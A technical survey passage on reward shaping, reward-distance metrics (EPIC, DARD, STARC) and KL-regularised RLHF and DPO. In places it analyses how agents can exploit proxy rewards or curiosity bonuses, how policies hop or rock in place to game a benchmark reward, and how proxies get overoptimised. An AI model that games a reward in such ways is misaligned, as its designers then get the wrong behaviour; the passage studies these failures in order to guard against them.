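Potentials can be hard to write down, and an adviser often finds it easier to reward particular actions directly. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan, Devlin and others proposed a way to turn any such advice into a potential. Their method learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), using the negative of the advice as the reward. Once the learning settles, Φ(s, a) equals minus the advice plus γ times the next value, Φ(s′, a′), so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice. They argued that the agent only had to correct for the initial potential, and needed no correction if that was zero.

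In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found an error in the proof. At step t, the shaped Q-values differ from the true ones by the current potential Φₜ(s, a), so the initial potential is the right correction only for the first step. An agent that makes no correction optimises the task reward plus the advice, so bad advice can change what it learns.

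They demonstrated this on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an adviser that gave an extra reward of 1 for each move away from it. An agent trained without shaping learned the shortest route, but the agent using the 2015 method did not, even with more exploration. The original tests used only good advice, so they could not have revealed the problem.

Adding the current potential back to the Q-values restored the optimal policy, but with an adviser who rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than the unshaped one. Positive advice drives the potential steadily downwards, so the value the agent adds back is more negative than the values it used earlier for shaping. The correction therefore discourages the actions that the adviser recommended.

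Behboudian and colleagues propose leaving the reward unchanged. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns ordinary Q-values and a separate set of values for the advice. It chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two, and the weight on the advice falls to zero during training. PIES found the best route on the small grid despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unshaped agent on a 20-by-20 grid and at balancing a pole on a cart.

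The repair is sound, but it works by removing the advice before training ends. It ensures a good final policy only if the agent can still unlearn what bad advice taught it. In the small-grid tests, the researchers also made the weight fall ten times as fast for bad advice as for good advice, so a designer who does not know whether the advice is good has to guess the rate.

### Shaping as a head start

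A shaping reward can affect learning even though it leaves every comparison between policies unchanged. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why by comparing two agents that each keep a table of Q-values. One starts with values Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives none.

After each move, an agent adjusts its Q-value in proportion to an error, which is the reward plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state, minus the old Q-value. The shaped agent's reward includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The other agent's Q-values are higher by Φ(s′) in the next state and by Φ(s) in the current one, which adds the same amount to the error after discounting. If the two agents have the same experiences, they make the same adjustments, so their Q-values for every action in a state s always differ by Φ(s).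 Any action-selection rule that depends only on differences between Q-values, as the usual ones do, therefore gives each action the same probability for both agents.

Shaping with a fixed potential thus amounts to giving the learner an initial guess at how good each state is. If the guess is perfect, so that Φ(s) is the best return obtainable from s, the task becomes very easy, because the best actions have a shaped value of zero and all others have a negative value. Ng and colleagues ran experiments on a grid where moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time. They estimated the steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential. A poor guess can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when initial values are too low, the time needed to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. For tasks with discrete states, he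 recommends setting the initial Q-values directly instead of using shaping.

A designer cannot easily set a neural network's initial outputs state by state. Müller and Kudenko show that initial values strongly affect learning even with a perfect potential. On a 25-by-25 grid, agents that started with all Q-values at 1 or at −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Agents that started at zero converged quickly but took much longer to stabilise, and starting at a small non-zero value solved that problem. As an alternative, they add a constant to the potential of every non-final state, which shifts the shaped rewards to suit the network's initial values. In theory this constant does not change the ranking of policies, but it sped up learning in their experiments.

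### Exploration bonuses

Many agents earn a curiosity bonus, for instance when they reach unfamiliar states or see something they failed to predict. In the "noisy TV" problem, this bonus distracts an agent, which stops to watch a screen that changes channels at random because it can never predict the next picture. A curiosity bonus depends on everything the agent has seen before, so it cannot be expressed using a potential that depends only on the current state.

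One solution, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), adds bonuses during a run and subtracts their total at the end, so that every run's discounted bonuses sum to zero and the order of policies is unchanged. Because the final subtraction is itself discounted, it has to be scaled up to cancel the earlier bonuses. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a run of 1,000 steps, this means multiplying the discounted total by about 23,000. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with extremely sparse rewards, and the agent never scored a point. A generalised version, which subtracts each bonus after a set delay, worked best with a delay of one step but still did worse than an agent with an ordinary curiosity bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the order of policies.

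Forbes and colleagues also tested an adapted version of PIES that reduced the curiosity bonus to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, but as the bonus disappeared, its score fell sharply and never recovered. In this game, an agent seems to need the bonus for far longer than PIES allows.

Their own method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only when it would reverse a preference. The agent estimates future game rewards and future bonuses separately. If an action is worse than the current policy in terms of game rewards, ADOPS lowers its bonus as far as needed for it to look worse with bonuses included. If an action is at least as good, ADOPS raises its bonus as far as needed for it to still look at least as good. This does not contradict the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which concerns added rewards that must be safe in every environment, because ADOPS uses information about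 the environment at hand.

All versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the ordinary curiosity bonus. The difference was statistically significant for the best version (p = 0.038, with 20 runs per method), which phases in the corrections as the agent's estimates improve. ADOPS's guarantee is weaker than that of potential-based shaping. It assumes that the estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that a small change would improve. It also covers only the set of optimal policies, not the order of inferior ones.

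Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, keep the potential-based form but let the potential depend on the agent's whole history, such as the number of different states it has visited. They prove that if such a potential is bounded and never falls, the agent cannot converge on a policy that exploits the bonus at the expense of the real reward. After enough training, the potential can barely rise any further, so no behaviour can gain much from it. Bahrpeyma states the result more cautiously, saying that the regret eventually falls below any chosen level but need not reach zero. Lidayan and colleagues report that a potential of this kind improved exploration in Mountain Car, a standard control task, without misleading the agent.

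### Learned potentials

Potential-based shaping is particularly attractive when guidance is easy to obtain but unreliable. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show pairs of images to a small model that handles both images and text, and ask it which image is closer to a stated goal. They fit a score to its answers and use it as the potential when training a simulated robot arm. For comparison, they train other agents with a method that adds a score learned from such answers directly to the reward.

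The potential sped up learning in all five main tasks, compared with a reward for success alone. The direct method hindered learning in three of them, and labelling errors could make it settle on inferior policies. In the button-pressing task, the vision model labelled only 59 per cent of image pairs correctly, but the agent with the learned potential still did better than one with a human-designed reward. On two further tasks, the labels were no better than chance, and shaping helped only slightly.

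A harsher test used artificial labels with controlled accuracy. Even when every label was wrong, agents learned to pursue the real reward, as the theorem predicts, though they tended to start more slowly than unshaped agents. This is good evidence that shaping can preserve the intended behaviour in practice. But the theorem does not fully cover this system, because the system keeps revising the potential and recomputing the shaping rewards of stored moves.

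Researchers now apply potential-based shaping to language models, usually with weaker claims. *TACO* (2026) trains models to use tools and rewards each tool call by how much it improves the model's answer at that point. This reward is a difference of potentials with a discount factor of 1. But the training algorithm normalises rewards across groups of runs instead of adding them step by step, so *TACO* presents the theorem as a reason to think the signal is sound, not as a guarantee for the whole system. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which trains models to write computer-checked proofs, likewise uses potential-based shaping only as a guide to designing good rewards for single steps. The ideal potential would depend on the true value of each partial proof, which is not available during training.

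## The case for measuring distance: reward equivalence and regret bounds

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies exactly, but it only helps a designer who already has the target reward and wants to add to it. A reward that a system learns from human comparisons or demonstrations will almost never match the target's ranking exactly. The designer then needs to know how far the learned reward is from the target, and how much target reward the system could lose by optimising it. Several researchers have tried to define a distance between reward functions that is small when it is safe to optimise one in place of the other.

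### Why the obvious measures mislead

The simplest way to measure the distance between two reward functions is to write each as a list of numbers and take the Euclidean distance between the lists. The earlier examples of rescaled and reversed scores showed that this distance can be large for rewards that rank all policies in the same order and small for rewards that rank them in opposite orders.

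Developers more often check a learned reward on held-out data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this shows only that the reward is accurate on data of that kind, and optimising the reward leads to behaviour unlike that in the data. Another common check is to train a policy on the learned reward and score it on the target. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this takes a lot of computation and that a poor score may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. A good score can also mislead, since a reward that ranks the best option correctly but the second-best wrongly can score well until the best option becomes unavailable.

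### When two rewards are equivalent

A useful distance should be zero for rewards that rank all policies alike. Skalse and Abate identify these rewards for an environment with finitely many states and actions, fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor. Two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution over next states.

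Redistribution is possible because a reward can depend on where an action leads. If an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 0 for arriving there have the same average as rewards of 10 and −9. Any change that preserves the average reward of every action in every state also preserves every policy's expected return. Rewards for impossible transitions can change in any way. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is a case of shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

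These three changes are clearly harmless, and a geometric picture used by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues helps show why no others are. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, here with a separate count for each next state. The points fill a flat-sided solid. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's return measures how far its point lies in that direction. Two rewards rank all policies alike only if their directions agree once we remove any part perpendicular to the solid. Shaping and redistribution change exactly that part.

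The perpendicular part usually accounts for most of a reward function's dimensions. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries, but the solid has 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions. The other 4,000 dimensions don't affect the ranking of policies.

Many more changes preserve only the optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them in their paper on invariance. Each state s can take any number ψ(s) as its new value, provided the rewards meet two conditions. For each action that was optimal in s, the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state must equal ψ(s). For every other action, this sum must be lower, by any amount. In the three-answer example, A can have any score as long as B and C have lower ones. The proxy with scores 1, 0 and 0.5 qualifies, and so does one with scores 1, −100 and 0.99.

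### Invariance partitions

Skalse and colleagues use such results to work out which data can teach a system a good enough reward. For anything computed from a reward function, such as its Q-values or its optimal policies, they group all the rewards that give the same result. These groups form an *invariance partition*.

Even with unlimited data, a learning system that observes expert behaviour cannot distinguish between rewards that would produce the same behaviour. Grouping these rewards together gives a partition that shows how much ambiguity remains. A second partition groups rewards that have the same optimal policies. A designer who wants to compute an optimal policy can use any reward in the same group as the true one, so this partition shows how much ambiguity the designer can tolerate. The data are sufficient if every group in the first partition lies inside a single group in the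 second.

| What is computed from the reward | Changes to the reward that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Q-values | redistribution |
| Behaviour of an expert who errs in a known way | redistribution, shaping |
| Ranking of all policies | redistribution, shaping, positive scaling |
| Set of optimal policies | every change that preserves the optimal policies |

The expert in the second row is "Boltzmann-rational": the probability that it takes an action grows exponentially with the action's value, at a known rate. The frequency of its mistakes shows how much worse the other actions are, so its behaviour reveals more about the reward than that of a perfect expert, which shows only which actions are best.

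The same is true of comparisons. People who never make mistakes would reveal only that A is better than B and B is better than C, which fits both the target rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and the proxy rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0. Suppose instead that the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are five times the difference in reward. People would then choose A over B 73 per cent of the time under the target rewards, but 99 per cent of the time under the proxy. With enough comparisons, a system could tell the two apart. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

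Some pairs of data sources are incomparable, meaning each can distinguish reward functions that the other cannot, so combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. But Skalse and colleagues find that most of the sources they study are ambiguous in similar ways within a single environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

### EPIC

An invariance partition shows whether two rewards are equivalent, but a learned reward usually isn't equivalent to the target. Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to measure how much two rewards differ. It first removes the effect of shaping. The designer chooses a distribution over states and another over actions, and replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by action a with

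R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E denotes the average over A drawn from the action distribution and S and S′ drawn independently from the state distribution. Shaping R with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The average reward for leaving s also contains −Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels it. The term with the average reward for leaving s′ cancels γΦ(s′), and the last term removes the remaining constant.

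The second step removes differences in scale. It computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance of √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of following a policy that is optimal for the proxy, instead of one that is optimal for the target, is at most

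16K × ‖R‖₂ × D / (1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the target rewards. K must be large if either optimal policy makes some transition much more often than that transition occurs in the coverage distribution. With 32 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 4,096. If γ is 0.95, the factor multiplying ‖R‖₂ × D can then reach 1.3 million. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it is of little use for predicting regret at the distances researchers measure.

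In practice, EPIC distance predicted policy returns better than this bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested it on a task in which an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. A reward fitted to reward labels had a distance of 0.036 from the true reward, and one fitted to preferences had a distance of 0.069. Policies trained on these rewards had average returns of about −5.5 and −5.6, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. Two rewards inferred from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies had returns of −27 and −31.

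However, the researchers also built a reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. An agent acting at random rarely reached that spot, so when the coverage distribution came from such an agent, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, lower than for any of the learned rewards. Yet policies trained on Mirage had a return of −30. Using a mixture of random and expert behaviour raised the distance to 0.40.

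### DARD

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) show in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that this can make EPIC useless for learned rewards, whose values for such transitions are arbitrary. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), takes the next states from a model of the environment. The adjusted reward becomes

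R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The second step is the same as in EPIC.

In a task where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls, Wulfe and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a shaped version of the true reward. The distance between the network's reward and the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC but 0.028 under DARD. DARD's distance better matched the training results, since policies trained on the network's reward did at least as well as those trained on the true reward.

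In Reacher, a task with a simulated robot arm, EPIC measured a slightly smaller distance to the true reward for a reward learned from preferences (0.165) than for one learned from labels (0.182). But policies trained on the preference reward had an average return of 33, compared with 82 for the label reward. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but its distances (0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for labels) give little indication of how much the returns differed.

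DARD is also sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions have nearly identical rewards, as often happens in robotics. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out that the last term of the formula pairs S′ with S″, which may be an impossible transition because S″ follows s′, not S′. They describe a loop of three states and two rewards that are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. The two rewards rank all policies alike, but the DARD distance between them is positive. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD.

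### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues propose a whole family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics. There are three steps:

1. *Canonicalise.* Replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. The replacement must be linear in the reward.
2. *Normalise.* Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero, to remove differences in scale.
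3. *Compare.* Take the distance between the two results, using the Euclidean distance or any other measure that stays within constant factors of it.

Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL) is one way to canonicalise. The designer picks any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and calculates the expected return V(s) from each state. The new reward for taking action a in state s is the average, over next states S′, of R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s). This is how much better it is to take a once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow the fixed policy from the start. Averaging over next states removes redistribution, and the V terms remove shaping. Another way is to choose the representative with the smallest Euclidean length, as Skalse and Abate (2024) do in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They also halve the final distance so it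 runs from 0 to 1.

For a single choice between answers, subtracting the mean reward from each answer's reward gives the smallest representative. The target rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 become 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6, and dividing by their Euclidean length of 0.75 gives 0.53, 0.27 and −0.80. The same steps turn the proxy scores of 1, 0 and 0.5 into 0.71, −0.71 and 0. The Euclidean distance between the two results is 1.27, on a scale where 2 means exactly opposite.

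| Proxy scores for A, B, C | Raw distance from target | STARC distance | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.85, 0.95, 0 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 5, 4.6, 3 | 6.28 | 0 | 0 |

The STARC distance ranks the proxies in the same order as their largest possible regret, while the raw distance ranks the perfect proxy last. After the first two steps, every non-constant reward lies on a circle. All rewards that order the mixtures exactly as the target does fall on a single point, but those that only share its best answer cover a third of the circle. Two rewards with the same best answer can therefore be almost 1.73 apart.

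Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove two main theorems about these metrics. Let J₁ be the expected return under the target R₁, and J₂ the expected return under the proxy R₂. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever the proxy scores policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the target return lost by moving from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst achievable target returns. A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some such pair of policies loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). Every STARC metric is both sound and complete, so a small distance guarantees low worst-case regret and a large one high worst-case regret. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

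The bound applies to every pair of policies, including partly trained ones. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than the theorem Gleave and colleagues proved for EPIC, which covers only optimal policies.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete distances are equivalent up to constants, meaning that each is at most a fixed multiple of the other. They conclude that one should not expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics. This is true of the form of the guarantee, but the constants depend on the environment and may be large, so two STARC metrics can differ in how well they predict regret, as the experiments below confirm.

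### The dispute over EPIC's guarantee

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues extend EPIC's regret bound to all pairs of policies, but they also prove that EPIC is not sound. An example shows how both can be true. An agent repeatedly chooses action 1 or action 2, and each action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. The target and the proxy both give a reward of 100 for landing in X and −100 for landing in Y. The target also gives 1 for action 1, and the proxy gives 1 for action 2.

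Since the agent can't affect where it lands, only the bonus matters, and the proxy reverses the target's ranking of policies. The STARC distance is therefore as large as possible. But the large terms that the two rewards share dominate the correlation, so with uniform distributions the EPIC distance is only about 0.005. If those terms were 10,000 instead of 100, it would be 0.00005.

EPIC's bound still holds here, because it multiplies the distance by the size of the rewards, which is about 100. Soundness compares the loss with the gap between the best and worst returns, which depends only on the bonus. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues argue that this is the more relevant comparison, since designers want to know how much of the achievable reward they might lose. Their argument is convincing for a known environment. The proxy in the example leads to the worst possible policy, even though its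 EPIC distance is only 0.005.

In EPIC's defence, Gleave and colleagues designed it to be independent of the transition probabilities, which may differ once the system is in use. If action 2 led to X 51 per cent of the time, it would earn an average of 2 more per step from landings than action 1, which outweighs the target's bonus of 1 for action 1. Action 2 would then be optimal under both the target and the proxy, so the small EPIC distance between them would be reasonable.

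Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a grid. Two rewards with an EPIC distance of 0.27 have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends to, but not if the grid is slippery. They also note that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If actions have no effect, all policies have the same return, so regret is zero whatever the rewards are. A measure that doesn't depend on the environment therefore cannot be complete in every environment.

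Skalse, Motwani and colleagues reply that a designer can calculate a STARC metric for the environment where the system will operate, and that VAL requires only samples of that environment's transitions. This works if the designer can collect those samples in advance. A company that sells a robot for use in homes it has never seen can't, so it has more reason to use EPIC.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) raises a different objection, about how much computation VAL requires. Reward distances are meant to avoid training a policy, but VAL needs a policy's value function under each reward, and calculating it can take about as much work as some methods of finding an optimal policy. However, the policy can be simple, and it stays fixed.

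### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested 223 measures in randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For 49,152 pairs of rewards, they calculated each measure and the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other. With Euclidean distance in the last two steps, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL. VAL did better than EPIC's way of removing shaping in 40 of the 42 combinations of normalisation and distance tested.

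The choice of norm also mattered. Replacing Euclidean distance with the sum of absolute differences raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. Combining EPIC's first step with distances based on the largest single difference lowered the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. These results favour STARC, but they concern random rewards in small environments and measure only the regret of optimal policies.

In larger environments, the distance has to be estimated. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues did this in Reacher, using VAL and Euclidean distance to compare the true reward with four others. Their estimates were 0.90 for a shaped version of the true reward, 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates are in the right order, but the first should have been 0 and the last 2.

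They suggest that all noise increases the distance because the method adds up absolute values. That would explain the first error but not the last, which is an underestimate. Independent errors in the two estimates would explain both, because they make any two rewards look less related and so move the distance towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. Either way, a designer could use these estimates to rank candidate rewards, but not to calculate a regret bound.

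### Recent uses

All these methods need a target reward to compare against. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distance metrics for offline evaluation when the true rewards are available, which is rare outside benchmarks. When there is no target, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other, reasoning that a reward several methods agree on is more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods learn from the same flawed data.

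Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Learning from Failures*. They used a public toxicity classifier as the true reward, trained models to be less toxic, and then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs. Their method gives extra weight to pairs of outputs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They report that it recovers the true reward more faithfully than standard methods, based partly on STARC comparisons between the recovered and true rewards.

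*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to compare rewards from vision-language models with the true reward. Fine-tuning brought them substantially closer in every environment tested. The paper takes this as evidence that the reward itself had improved, and that the better policies were not just a side effect of shaping.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function and revises it after seeing how a policy trained on it behaves. Additional rounds brought diminishing returns. The researchers think this is probably because later rounds mainly reweight existing terms instead of changing the reward's structure, and they offer an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence.

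A small distance from a reference reward is reassuring only if the reference reward is sound, and the reward supplied with a benchmark can be a poor target. On a benchmark for humanoid robots, the same researchers wrote simple policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place. These policies earned about as much of the supplied reward for walking and crawling as the best trained policies. A learned reward at zero distance from the supplied reward would have the same fault.

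## The case for staying near a reference policy: KL-regularized RLHF

Developers of chat models have no target reward to measure a proxy against. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people which of two responses is better, fit a reward model to these judgments, and train the language model to produce responses that score well. The compared responses usually come from an earlier version of the model, so the reward model is most reliable on similar responses. Developers therefore use that version as a reference policy and penalise the model for moving away from it. How well this guards against a flawed proxy depends on how the penalty measures distance.

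### The objective and its optimum

Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the reference policy gives response y to prompt x, and let R(x, y) be the proxy reward. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The number β sets the price of divergence. A large β keeps the model close to the reference policy, and a small one lets it pursue reward.

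The best policy has an exact formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive along the lines of earlier work:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Each response's reference probability is raised or lowered according to the exponential of its reward, so a response that the reference policy never gives still has probability zero.

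To derive the formula, rearrange it to give R = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt, and averaging over responses drawn from π, gives

E[R] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Any other policy, including one produced by stopping training early, falls short of the optimal objective value by exactly β KL(π‖π*). If the model cannot represent π*, the best policy it can represent is therefore the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*).

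However, this precision applies to the proxy, and the exponential can magnify the proxy's errors. At β = 0.1, overrating a response by 0.1 multiplies its odds relative to a correctly rated one by about 2.7. At β = 0.01, the same error multiplies them by about 22,000. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes RLHF as an "exponential tilting" of response quality and finds that it can amplify the errors of a misaligned reward.

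### Which changes to the reward matter

Adding a function of the prompt alone, f(x), to the reward does not change the optimal policy, because the factor exp(f(x)/β) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels. Human comparisons cannot determine f(x), because people compare two responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that comparisons identify a reward only up to such shifts. This ambiguity is harmless because the optimal policy is the same for every choice of f.

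Rescaling the reward does change the optimal policy, because multiplying the reward by k has the same effect as dividing β by k. The earlier proxy with scores 5, 4.6 and 3 is twice the target plus a constant, so optimising it at β = 1 gives the policy that the target would give at β = 0.5. A proxy that ranks all policies in the same order as the target is therefore still safe, but the designer has to choose β to suit its scale.

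A proxy that shares only the target's best answer no longer guarantees the intended optimal policy, because the KL penalty keeps the policy from always giving that answer. The proxy in the earlier example scored answers A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.5, while their true rewards were 1, 0.8 and 0. If the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time and β is 0.5, the policy optimised on this proxy gives the worthless answer C 24 per cent of the time. Its expected true reward is 0.74, compared with 0.85 for a policy optimised on the target with the same penalty.

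### Direct preference optimization

RLHF normally takes two stages, and the second takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate new responses throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula for π* to merge the stages into one method, direct preference optimization (DPO).

They assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ equal R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂). The rearranged formula expresses each of these rewards as β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z(x). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the β log Z(x) terms cancel, and the log-odds become

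β log(π*(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)).

The reward no longer appears in this expression, so a developer can replace π* with the model being trained and adjust that model until these log-odds fit the human judgments. The training loss is the logistic loss used in classification, with this difference as the margin and y₁ as the preferred response.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. At every level of KL divergence, DPO reached a higher reward than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO trained on the true reward. PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, so the gap shows how far PPO's training fell short of it.

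The two methods share that optimum only under three conditions. First, people's preferences have to follow the Bradley-Terry model. If those preferences depend on anything besides a difference in scores, there may be no reward for either method to recover.

The second condition is that the policy class contains π*. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO with a restricted class lowers the model's true reward below its starting value.

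Third, the comparisons have to cover every response that matters. Suppose people compare only two responses to a prompt, and the fitted policy should give the first four times as often as the second. The DPO loss depends only on that ratio, so a policy can fit the data perfectly while giving these responses 8 and 2 per cent of the time and a response nobody has judged the other 90 per cent.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no policy can make any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference policy does. Two-stage RLHF needs this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, because it measures the divergence on responses that the model currently produces. DPO never samples such responses, and the KL divergence between its policy and the reference policy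 can become infinite. Song and colleagues also tried a hybrid that trains on preference comparisons as DPO does but measures KL divergence on fresh samples. It outperformed DPO at summarising forum posts and stayed closer to the reference policy.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further condition, that the RLHF optimum must favour the response people prefer. This can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the worse response. If the reference policy gives the worse of two responses 100 times as often, and the better one's reward is higher by 2β, the optimum multiplies the better one's odds by e², or about 7.4, so the model still gives the worse response about 14 times as often.

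This limit of KL-regularised training applies to both RLHF and DPO. The cancellation above works whichever response π* favours, so with unlimited Bradley-Terry data and a rich enough policy class, DPO arrives at the same policy as RLHF, including its preference for the worse response. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF produces such policies too. They also argue that DPO's gradient weakens as the model improves on the reference policy, so training may stall while the model still favours the wrong response. Stalling would keep the model from reaching the optimum, whereas the constraint they add to the objective, which pushes the model to favour preferred responses outright, changes the optimum itself.

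### A rare response with an inflated score

A small example shows the value and the weakness of the KL penalty. A model can give a good, a fair or a poor response to a prompt, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference policy gives the good and fair responses each 49 per cent of the time, and the poor one 2 per cent of the time. The proxy scores the three responses at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the poor response slightly above the good one.

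Few tests would catch this. If we draw pairs of different responses from the reference policy, the proxy picks the better one 92 per cent of the time. The formula for π* gives the following policies:

| | Good | Fair | Poor | Proxy reward | True quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
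| β = 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| β = 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

As β falls, probability first moves from the fair response mostly to the good one, because the proxy correctly scores the good response well above the fair one. The poor response starts with a low probability and scores only 0.02 higher than the good one, so it receives most of the probability only once β is well below 0.02. Quality peaks at about 0.862 when β is near 0.035, and drops below the reference policy's when β is less than about 0.008. The proxy reward keeps rising even as quality falls, a pattern that researchers call overoptimisation.

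So the penalty can make a flawed proxy useful, but only within a range of β that the designer cannot determine from the proxy reward. Without the penalty, optimizing this proxy selects the worst response.

### Why KL divergence is a weak safeguard

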